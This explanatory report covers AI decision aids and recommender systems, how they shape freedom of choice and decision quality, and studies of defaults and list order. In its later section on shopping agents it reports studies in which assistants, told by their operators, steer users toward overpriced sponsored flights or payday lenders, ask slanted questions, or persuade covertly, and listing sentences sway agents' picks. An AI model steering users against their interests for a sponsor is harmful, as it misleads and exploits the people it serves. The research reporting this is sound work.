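# AI recommendations, freedom of choice and the quality of decisions

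## Decision aids and the meanings of freedom of choice

A decision aid is software that helps a person decide. It may predict something the person needs to know, put the options in order, cut them to a shortlist, recommend one, or set what happens if the person does nothing. Shops, hospitals, courts and employers use decision aids, as do people who let a streaming service suggest a film. Researchers mainly ask whether people decide better with the aid than by their own judgement, and whether it leaves them more or less free. Both "better" and "free" have several meanings, and an aid can do well in one sense and badly in another.

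### Five kinds of aid

Decision aids differ most in how much of the choice they leave to the person. Aids that only make a prediction leave nearly all of it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives the example of software, used in some hospitals, that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the clinician. The clinician still has to work out what to do.

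A ranking compares the options themselves and puts them in order, without removing any from the list. Most recommender systems, which pick and order items for a user from a large catalogue, work this way. A shortlist drops most of the options. Buijsman and colleagues, for example, discuss a hiring manager whose résumé filter cuts 250 applicants to five or six. A shortlist can also be binding, meaning that the user must choose from it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment with a wildfire game in which software picked a subset of the possible moves and the player had to choose among those.

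A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. An agent does the most for the person, because it chooses an option and then acts on it. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes shopping agents that compare products, choose one and pay for it.

The idea of a scale predates this software. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At the next three, the computer offers a full set of alternatives, then a few, then one. Defaults are hard to place on this scale because they remove no options but decide the outcome for everyone who doesn't act.

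The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats a human making the final decision as a defining property of decision support, which would exclude agents from that category. But making the final decision can take very different forms. In one study tabulated in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), people rated their confidence that an item was a deepfake and could then revise their answer after seeing a model's prediction. In another, a person compared a face with a record and accepted or rejected the machine's recommendation about entry. Someone who clicks "accept" without looking has formally made the final decision, just like someone who has thought it through.

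Delegating a decision is also a choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who uses the term "choice engine" for an AI tool that recommends options suited to a consumer, has argued that people often prefer not to choose. *Forcing People To Choose Is Paternalistic* (Sunstein, 2017) concludes that institutions that insist on active choosing may override the wishes they mean to respect. Sunstein adds in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* that some people pay considerable sums to have someone else choose for them.

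### What is available, what people notice and what is worth choosing

An option set is the set of options a person has at the moment of choice. Suppose an online shop lists 10,000 products and a shopper inspects five before buying. The formal option set contains all 10,000 products, and the noticed option set contains the five the shopper inspected. The worthwhile option set contains the products that would serve the shopper's purposes, say forty.

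When a recommender reorders the catalogue, every product remains on sale at the same price, and a patient shopper could reach any of them. But the new order may replace all five products the shopper looks at. *Behind the Paper*, a researcher's account of work on AI and choice, reports that "outcomes felt guided" even though the platforms took no options away.

A shopper who picked five products at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting even one of the forty worthwhile ones, which is why people want help. An aid that reliably includes one in its five recommendations does the shopper more good than a thousand extra products would. But it could equally recommend the five products that earn the shop most, and the formal option set would be the same.

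Availability itself comes in degrees. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) presents the philosopher's example of Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina, who have the same four alternatives every night for a week: job applications, logic problems, essays, or drinks with friends. Some of these options are much harder for Willy to take up. Côté objects that existing measures of freedom treat an option as either accessible or not. Similarly, a shopper can reach a product on page 400 of the search results, but that access hardly ever matters.

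Judging whether options are "worth choosing" also requires a standard. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall distinguishes how well a set of options serves a person's own outlook from how good the options really are. Both matter. A catalogue of excellent books contributes little to the autonomy of someone who isn't interested in any of them.

### Counting options, or valuing the best one

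Economists have tried to measure freedom of choice by ranking option sets. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, began with three axioms that look harmless:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two distinct options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

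They proved that under any transitive ranking that satisfies all three, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B exactly when A has at least as many members as B.

A travel example shows how the axioms force this result, and what is wrong with it. Anna can travel only by train, and Ben only by red bus. Neither has a choice, so the axioms rank them as equally free. If both can also take a blue bus, the axioms require them to remain equally free, so a train and a blue bus offer exactly as much freedom as a red bus and a blue bus. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, make this objection with a train and two cars. Having only one vehicle available may be equally bad whichever vehicle it is, but it does not follow that two colours of the same vehicle are as good as two ways to travel. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) write in *Ranking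 Sets of Objects* that even Pattanaik and Xu thought counting options too naive.

The rival approach values a set by its best member. If u(x) is how much the person values option x, then v(A) = max u(x), taken over the options in A. Today the traveller values the train at 10 and each bus at 6. Counting options ranks the two buses above the train alone, 2 to 1, while the best-member rule ranks the train higher, 10 to 6. Under the best-member rule, adding a bus to the train also doesn't raise the set's value, since she would take the train anyway.

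That last verdict looks wrong if she might change her mind. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and an item from it later. Such a person may strictly prefer the union of two sets to either set alone, which cannot happen under the best-member rule. Kreps proved that, under suitable conditions, people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. In a simple version, we find the value of a set's best member under each possible taste and average these values. Suppose that tomorrow the traveller is equally likely to value the train at 10 and buses at 6, or the train at 6 and buses at 10.

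| Option set | Number of options | Best option today | Average best option tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Red bus, blue bus | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Train, red bus | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Train, red bus, blue bus | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the red bus to the train gives her useful flexibility. Adding the blue bus as well still gives her nothing more, because she never cares about the colour. One could instead repair the counting rule by counting groups of similar options, a method Bervoets and Gravel credit to a later paper by Pattanaik and Xu. With the buses in one group, the full set counts as two, but someone has to decide which options are similar.

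No repair will satisfy everyone. Amartya Sen objected to the axiom that all single options offer equal freedom. He wrote that it would be absurd to call a man who wants to walk home just as free if he may only hop home on one leg as if he may only walk. Jones and Sugden proposed counting an added option only if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Under this rule, adding walking to hopping increases freedom, but adding hopping to walking does not. The set containing both therefore offers more freedom than hopping alone but no more than walking alone, which contradicts the axiom. Barberà and colleagues give the general proof.

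The claim that a recommender preserves freedom of choice is true if one measures freedom by the number of products in the catalogue, but unsettled otherwise. A shopper may notice five products with or without the recommender, yet the best of the five may be much better or much worse with it. Under the best-member rule, a shopper who could inspect all 10,000 products without effort, and never misjudged one, would gain nothing from a shorter list. A decision aid is useful under this rule only because searching takes effort and people make mistakes.

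There are reasons to value choosing besides getting the best item. Barberà and colleagues also list Mill's arguments that individual choice keeps a society diverse and that choosing develops a person's faculties, and Nozick's view that people give their lives meaning by shaping them. A shopping agent could deliver the best item every time without providing any of these benefits.

### Autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), concerns whether the desires behind the action are independent and authentic. Having more options does not necessarily make a person more autonomous. Autonomy has three conditions that bear on decision aids: adequate options, competence to judge them,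 and values that are the person's own.

An example from Joseph Raz makes it hard to deny that autonomy requires options, though some philosophers doubt it. A man has fallen into a pit. Nobody coerced or tricked him, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because nothing he can do there matters. Wall uses this example but also argues that more options are not always better. People have reason to limit their own options, for instance by marrying. Some options, like the Sirens' song, also tempt people into choices they did not previously want to make. Leaving out such an option can serve autonomy, though Wall grants that people also have an interest in encountering new options that might change their plans.

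Competence covers reasoning, planning and self-control. For someone using a decision aid, it also includes knowing when to doubt the aid. Radiologists learn the signs that an MRI scan has gone wrong, such as a patient failing to hold their breath. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems seldom come with such warning signs, so users struggle to tell a sound output from a failure.

Authenticity is the hardest condition to define. On one influential view, a desire is a person's own if the person endorses it on reflection. Critics reply that manipulation may have produced the endorsement as well as the desire, and that checking the endorsement by a further endorsement starts a regress. This objection applies to any aid that people use for years, because the aid may have helped to form the values by which they now approve of it. Historical accounts therefore ask how the person came to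 hold the values. Buijsman and colleagues propose that the person must at least be able to become aware that their values have shifted. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana (2025), in *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?*, apply the term "value capture" to consumers who adopt outside values, such as those in manipulative marketing, without critical reflection. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) adds that a person's reasons should cohere with their commitments and life plans, and argues that social media algorithms encourage people to act on reasons disconnected from both.

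Giving up control over one task need not reduce autonomy overall. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may build what they want faster with an assistant, and Buijsman and colleagues see little to regret in that. But there is a limit to how much control a person can give up and remain autonomous, because Wall distinguishes an autonomous life from one that is only autonomously chosen. Someone who freely decided to let software settle everything from then on would have chosen autonomously, but would no longer live an autonomous life in the continuing sense that Wall favours.

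### Decision quality, ground truth and intuition

Decision quality is how good a decision is by a stated standard, such as accuracy, money saved, well-being, or the chooser's own considered preferences. The standard needs to be stated because a decision can be good by one standard and bad by another. For example, the cheapest insurance policy saves money but may be the wrong choice for somebody who would worry about a large excess.

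A decision can be scored for accuracy only if there is a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Choosing a honeymoon has no correct answer, partly because tastes differ and partly because people often work out what they want while choosing, so an aid has no finished preference to match. *Who Are We Recommending To?* uses a honeymoon in Japan as its example of a choice to delegate least, because preferences are vague, outcomes are hard to verify and the stakes are high. Agents can safely take over when preferences are clear, outcomes are easy to verify and the stakes are low. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI, likewise gives software its lowest level of autonomy on tasks whose results are hard to verify, and restricts the software's use if errors would also be serious.

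Many important choices fall in between. A judge can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing the defendant. Even a perfect prediction may not settle the decision, because two patients with the same tumour and the same odds can reasonably choose different treatments. The quality of a decision therefore depends only partly on how accurately an aid predicts.

Decision aids are usually compared with intuition, meaning fast judgement, good or bad, made without explicit calculation. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) describes two research traditions: naturalistic decision making, which studies how experts succeed, and heuristics and biases, which studies how basic reasoning goes wrong. People still use intuition when they have an aid, as when a shopper buys the top result because it looks about right or a doctor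 overrides an alert on a hunch.

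## How recommender systems select options and whether they widen or narrow what people choose

A recommender system reduces a catalogue of thousands of items to the handful a user will notice. It usually retrieves plausible candidates, scores them, reorders them for variety, displays the best few, and later retrains on what users did. Whether people end up choosing from a wider or narrower range depends on design decisions at each of these stages, and on whether one looks at a single user or at all users together.

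### From the catalogue to the screen

Scoring every item in detail for every visitor would take too long, so a recommender system begins with a faster method that finds perhaps a few hundred candidates. Online shops mostly use collaborative filtering, which treats two products as similar if the same people tend to view or buy both, and retrieves products similar to those the user has already looked at. Panels headed "Customers who bought this item also bought" work this way. A content-based system instead compares the attributes of the products, such as author or genre. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports that, according to a website-testing firm, only two of several hundred companies with recommenders used content-based ones. The choice of method affects variety, because a collaborative filter can't recommend a product that nobody has viewed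 or bought yet.

The system then predicts what the user would do with each candidate, such as click on it, buy it or send it back. A common way to combine these predictions is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i)

The software uses data to estimate each p, the probability that user u takes a particular action with item i. People at the company choose each w, the weight for that action. If a shop gives a click a weight of 1, a purchase 20 and a return −15, an item with probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 for those actions scores 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.35.

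The highest-scoring items are often near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses in the travel example. Many systems therefore rerank them. One well-known rule, maximal marginal relevance, builds the list one item at a time. If S is the set of items already on the list, the next item is the candidate i with the highest value of

λ · rel(i) − (1 − λ) · max sim(i, j), with the maximum taken over the items j in S.

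Here rel(i) is the item's relevance, sim(i, j) is its similarity to an item already on the list, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of relevance relative to variety. Suppose a thriller is already on the list. Its sequel has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to the thriller of 0.9, while a comedy has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 0.7, the sequel scores 0.595 − 0.27 = 0.325 and the comedy scores 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so the comedy comes next. With λ at 0.9, the sequel scores 0.675 and the comedy 0.53, so the sequel comes next.

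The display determines how many items the user sees and in what order. The retailer in Lee and Hosanagar's study showed six recommendations by default, and more on wide screens. Its software worked from 60 days of views and purchases and recalculated the similarities between products every three days.

### What the ranking aims at

A hypothetical example shows how much a recommender's selection depends on its objective. Suppose a shop can recommend one of three products, everyone who clicks also buys, and the shop earns a commission on each sale.

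| Option | Value to the user | Click probability | Commission | Expected commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.10 | $2 | $0.20 |
| B | 7 | 0.20 | $5 | $1.00 |
| C | 5 | 0.15 | $12 | $1.80 |

A ranks first by value, B by clicks, and C by expected commission. The commission ranking is the reverse of the value ranking.

The shop's records show clicks and commissions, but not that A is worth 9 to this user. Companies therefore estimate value from behaviour, which can be a poor guide. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) cites a Mozilla Foundation project that found YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for leading people to videos they later regretted watching. Machidon objects more generally that recommenders put engagement before well-being and reduce people to what a company can measure.

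Even a shop that cared only about its users would have a reason to consider how likely they are to click, because a recommendation that everyone ignores helps nobody. Multiplying value by click probability gives 0.90 for A, 1.40 for B and 0.75 for C, so recommending B does the most good. A would become the better recommendation if a clearer description raised its click probability above about 0.16.

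Most companies care about both users and revenue. Suppose the shop adds w points to this expected value for every dollar of expected commission. B then scores 1.40 + 1.00w and C scores 0.75 + 1.80w, so C ranks first once w exceeds about 0.81. A small change in the weight can change which product the shop recommends, and the user would see only a different product in the same panel.

### Learning from its own recommendations

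Retraining a recommender system creates a feedback loop, because the clicks it learns from depend on what it showed earlier. Suppose 1,000 listeners would like two new songs equally, but by chance the first ten play song X six times and song Y four times. If the system then recommends only X, it will collect hundreds more plays of X and hardly any of Y. The data will look like strong evidence that listeners prefer X to Y, although few have come across Y.

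Chaney and colleagues (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this loop by simulation, which let them fix every user's true preferences in advance. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes software for such simulations, explains the set-up. At each step, every simulated user sees a list of the items with the highest predicted utility for them, with some others mixed in at random. The user picks one based on its place on the list and imperfect knowledge of how much they would enjoy it. To isolate the loop's effect, the researchers compared recommenders that train only once with ones that train repeatedly on users' choices.

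In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the feedback loop made users' choices more alike than perfectly matched recommendations would have, with no corresponding gain in utility. People with similar tastes would be expected to choose similar things, but the loop produced more similarity than taste explains. Unlike the simulated users, real people also hear about songs from friends and search for things by name, which gives a recommender some data that it did not shape. Designers can weaken the loop further by occasionally showing items they have little data on, though this makes some recommendations worse in the meantime.

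### One person's range and everybody's

When users become more alike, each of them may still be choosing from a wider range than before. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, illustrate this with four users and four items:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Items anyone chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | A | B | C | D | 4 |
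| After recommendations | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | 2 |

The range of what each user chooses has doubled, while the range across the whole population has halved. The reverse change would narrow each user's range and widen the population's.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used mathematical models and simulations to show that recommenders can widen the range of products each person buys while narrowing the range bought overall. A recommender can push each person towards new products, but it often pushes everyone towards the same ones. Popular products then grow more popular, which may keep people from products that would have suited them better. Customers can therefore truthfully report that recommendations helped them discover products, even as total sales become more concentrated. Fleder and Hosanagar also found that the result depends on basic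 design choices, so a company can pick a design that spreads sales more widely.

Lee and Hosanagar studied this question in a two-week field test in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. The data covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer assigned about a tenth of visitors to see recommendations based on what other people had viewed, and another tenth to see recommendations based on what other people had bought. The rest saw no recommendation panel.

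The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales. In the four-item example, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.5. At the retailer, both kinds of recommendation raised it for views and purchases, and those based on purchase data raised it more. Individual variety did not always fall with overall variety, and could rise. Customers explored new kinds of product, but similar customers explored the same ones.

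Total sales rose too, from 0.0358 purchases per user without recommendations to about 0.0376 with either kind, or roughly 5 per cent. Niche products sold more but lost market share. For example, if a bestseller went from 100 sales to 130 and a niche product from 10 to 11, the niche product's share would drop from 9.1 to 7.8 per cent. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on whether one cares about the niche product's survival or its prominence.

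The Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern. It ran for two weeks in spring 2019 with 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose podcasts it predicted the user would follow, based on their music listening and demographics. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country.

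Holtz and colleagues found that personalised shelves raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.90 per cent, mostly because more people tried a podcast at all. They measured variety as the entropy of each listener's categories, −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of listening in each category. The score is 0 for someone who plays only comedy and 0.69 for someone who splits their time equally between comedy and news. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51 per cent lower with personalised shelves. This figure isn't strictly a causal effect, because the people whom the shelves persuaded to start listening may differ from those who would have listened anyway. However, the researchers estimated that variety also fell among people who would have listened under either shelf.

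Meanwhile, listeners became less alike in their mix of categories. A measure of how far each person's mix differs from the average rose by 5.96 per cent.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Holtz and colleagues point to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures. The retail study measured how evenly sales spread over products, while the Spotify study compared people's mixes of categories. The control groups matter at least as much. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, so that study measured the effect of adding a recommender. In Spotify's control group, everyone of the same gender, age group and country saw the same list of popular podcasts. Almost any personalised list would make people differ more than that shared list would.

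Personalisation also affected listening in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. Streams there rose by 10.47 per cent, and the variety of listeners' streams was 3.31 per cent lower. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Claussen and colleagues that found a similar spillover on a news website. The experiment on the app lasted two weeks, which is too short to tell whether listeners' tastes had changed. That question is discussed in the section on repeated use.

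### Agents that choose for people

When an agent chooses for people, they lose the chance to pass over the popular item, which they still have when they see a list of recommendations. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to people's choices when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses on their behalf. The title alludes to a journalist's complaint that AI advisers were making her conventional.

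The studies measured the distinctiveness and diversity of each person's choices. Distinctiveness is how unusual the choices are, calculated from how unpopular the chosen items are among people in general. Diversity is how varied the choices are, and it has two versions. Topical diversity is how evenly the choices spread over categories such as music and sport, measured with entropy as in the Spotify study. Psychological diversity covers less obvious differences. The first study measured how much the chosen pages' followers varied in personality, and the second measured how much the descriptions of the chosen items varied in meaning.

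The first study used old records from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, the researchers took 50 pairs of pages that the user already followed and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose one page from each pair. The model did this as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personalised agent, with the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile that the model had written from their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. Because the user had chosen to follow both pages, the test shows which of a person's existing tastes an agent favours, but not whether the person would have chosen differently from the same pair.

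The second study made that comparison with 348 participants, who each browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 of each. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number from the same catalogues. The personalised agent worked from a summary of the participant's past conversations with ChatGPT.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Negative numbers mean the agent's choices were less distinctive or less diverse than the baseline.

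| | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic agent | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalised agent | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic agent | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts, personalised agent | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

The generic agent very strongly favoured popular films, books and podcasts. Giving it personal information removed that preference, and its picks were then less popular than those people made for themselves. Personal information also made each person's selection less varied, although compared with human choices the difference was small and appeared on only one of the two measures.

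The agent's selections were less diverse when it chose items one at a time instead of all together. They narrowed most when it also knew which items the person had already picked in that domain, because each new pick then served as further evidence of the person's taste, creating the same feedback loop within a single shopping list. The effect on distinctiveness was less consistent, as agents that knew only the person's earlier picks chose less popular items when they selected one at a time.

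By contrast, merely re-sorting the catalogue made little difference to the human participants, whose selections were about equally varied whether they saw the items in random order, a generic AI's order or a personalised order. They had to pick at least ten of only 150 items, so unlike a shopper facing 10,000 products, they had good reason to look past the top of the page.

Matz and colleagues did not test whether people would have enjoyed the agents' picks more or less than their own. A narrower selection could be better for somebody who knows what they like. But an agent can also match a person's tastes too closely. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees after a short interview with each. One agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already had.

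### How position and sellers' claims sway shopping agents

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the layout tricks that influence human shoppers also influence AI agents, which can read every product on a page. The researchers built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Three language models then chose a product for a typical customer.

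All three models chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the far left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias, and it persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

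The researchers estimated the effects with a logit model, in which a feature with coefficient β multiplies a product's odds of selection by e^β. If the model would otherwise choose the product with probability P, the new probability is

P·e^β / (1 − P + P·e^β).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label had a coefficient of 1.060, which raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to 24.3 per cent. The "Sponsored" label (−0.135) lowers the same product's chance to 8.9 per cent. But sellers who pay for sponsorship usually also get a better position, which can more than offset the label's effect. A product with a 10 per cent chance in the bottom row would have about a 25 per cent chance if it moved to the top row (1.224) and carried the "Sponsored" label.

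Those models date from 2025, and such biases can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports little position bias in most of the language models tested on randomly ordered lists, and more in humans. So agents may show more or less position bias than people, depending on the model and the task.

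Delegating purchases to AI agents could also concentrate the market. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, against about 25 per cent for the other two models, and no model ever chose certain brands of stapler. If millions of shoppers used the same agent, its quirks would shape sales across the market. The agents' purchases would also enter the data companies use to train later systems, a concern raised in *LLM Biases* (2026).

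Sellers can exploit an agent's habits through the text of a listing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) attached a single sentence, such as a claim that a product was a bestseller, to one of two matched products. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time, and used the extra price to measure the strength of the sentence. This showed differences that choice rates alone did not. At equal prices, the agent chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 per cent of the time for each of six kinds of sentence, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent.

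Some of this influence may be reasonable, since a product's popularity is a clue to its quality. But agents would pay considerably more for a product when told that nine out of ten buyers keep it than when told that one in ten returns it, although both statements give the same information.

### When the company behind the assistant wants a sale

A "Sponsored" label reaches the agent as part of the page. A company that runs a shopping assistant can also instruct the assistant directly, with very different results. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant's instructions mentioned a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. The assistant could recommend a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one costing $500 to $700. Ten open models, whose files anyone can download, recommended the expensive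 flight in 46.9 per cent of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. Two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0 per cent.

When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's. But this only helps people who suspect they need one. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help from an assistant whose instructions promoted payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials.

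An assistant can also bias a choice through the questions it asks, even when the final recommendation is honest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes a simulated customer choosing headphones who cares most about a feature on which model A excels, somewhat about comfort and least about battery life. Model B, the sponsor's product, is more comfortable, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. The customer truthfully answers "comfort", and a recommender that has no information about the sponsorship picks B. By the customer's full preferences, A scores 0.760 and B scores 0.525.

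Across 40 simulated cases, instructing the assistant to ask such slanted questions raised the sponsor's share of recommendations from 40 to 70 per cent. It made 12 customers worse off and none better off. Only telling the assistant that the platform would profit from one product changed nothing. Li's test therefore gives no reason to think that assistants ask slanted questions without explicit instructions. It does show that someone who inspected only the ranking would miss the problem.

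In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

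| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20 per cent of their choices would have been sponsored books, so moving those books up the page had little effect. Persuasion in conversation had a large effect, which the labels did not significantly reduce. All the books stayed available.

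It is harder to say whether the persuaded readers chose badly. Salvi and colleagues offered all readers a dollar in exchange for their book, and those in the persuasion conditions kept the book about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share of readers in the persuasion conditions who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when the sponsor's product is inferior or overpriced, as the flights in Maier and colleagues' test were.

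People may not notice even a measurable loss. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran parallel versions of its office market and gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Yet participants' average fairness ratings were nearly identical, at 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced.

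## How defaults, order and the number of options affect choices

The layout of a page can affect what shoppers buy because they examine only a few options, are often unsure what they want, and take the layout as a hint about what to buy. Researchers use the term choice architecture for the order, number, defaults and descriptions of the options. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters what people do without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, give the example of a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake but keeps the cake within reach and at the same price.

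### Defaults

Organ donor registration rates are in the high nineties in countries where people are registered unless they opt out, and far lower where they must opt in, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). Countries differ in other ways too, so an experiment gives a cleaner comparison. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) cites one in which 82 per cent of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42 per cent when not donating was the default, and 79 per cent when there was no default and everyone had to answer. Nearly all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults therefore came from the default against donating, which led many participants not to donate even though most people chose to when they had to answer.

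People may keep defaults partly because keeping one takes less effort than changing it. They may also read the default as advice from whoever designed the form. Or they may come to see the preselected option as already theirs, so that switching feels like giving something up. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, then favours the default. Suppose a website preselects an insurance policy with a low excess. A customer who switches to a cheaper policy loses the low excess and gains some money, and the loss counts for more. If the site had preselected the cheaper policy, switching would have meant losing money to gain a low excess, and the same customer might have kept the cheaper policy.

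These explanations lead to different predictions. If effort matters, people should stick with a default more often when it is harder to change. Chile, for example, made it harder to opt out of organ donation by requiring a notarised statement, where people had previously ticked a box when renewing their identity card. If implied advice matters, a default should have less effect when people distrust whoever set it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment that found this.

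A meta-analysis combined 58 sets of results, from 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out with opt-in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 cases, unclear in ten and negative in two. Defaults had more effect on consumer choices and less on environmental ones.

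To compare the explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how far each study's design involved effort, implied advice and a sense of ownership. Defaults worked better in studies that scored higher on implied advice or ownership, while the effort score made no difference. This is weak evidence that effort is unimportant, because few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to switch. Chikazoe, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) tested the three explanations in a randomised online experiment and found that ownership was the main driver. If that holds generally, customers who distrust a company may still stick with its defaults.

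### Order

People tend to read a list from the top and stop when they find something good enough or lose patience. Users of a search engine are likely to visit only the first page or two of results, as the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) notes in *‘Hypernudge’*. Click records alone cannot show how much position matters, however, because a good ranking puts the better items first. A simple model treats the chance of a click as the product of two probabilities:

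P(click on item i in position k) = eₖ × aᵢ

Here eₖ is the chance that a user looks at position k, and aᵢ is the chance that someone who looks at item i clicks on it. Suppose 90 per cent of visitors to a travel site look at the first hotel on the list and 40 per cent look at the second. Hotel A gets a click from 30 per cent of the people who look at it, and hotel B from 20 per cent. If the site always lists A first, 27 per cent of visitors click on A and 8 per cent on B. Judging by these clicks, A seems more than three times as appealing as B, when it is one and a half times as appealing.

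Showing the hotels in random order solves the problem:

| | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 27% | 12% |
| Hotel B | 18% | 8% |

Comparing clicks across a row shows the effect of position, which multiplies them by 2.25, and comparing down a column shows the difference in the hotels' appeal, a factor of 1.5. The experiment's drawback is that half the visitors see the worse hotel first.

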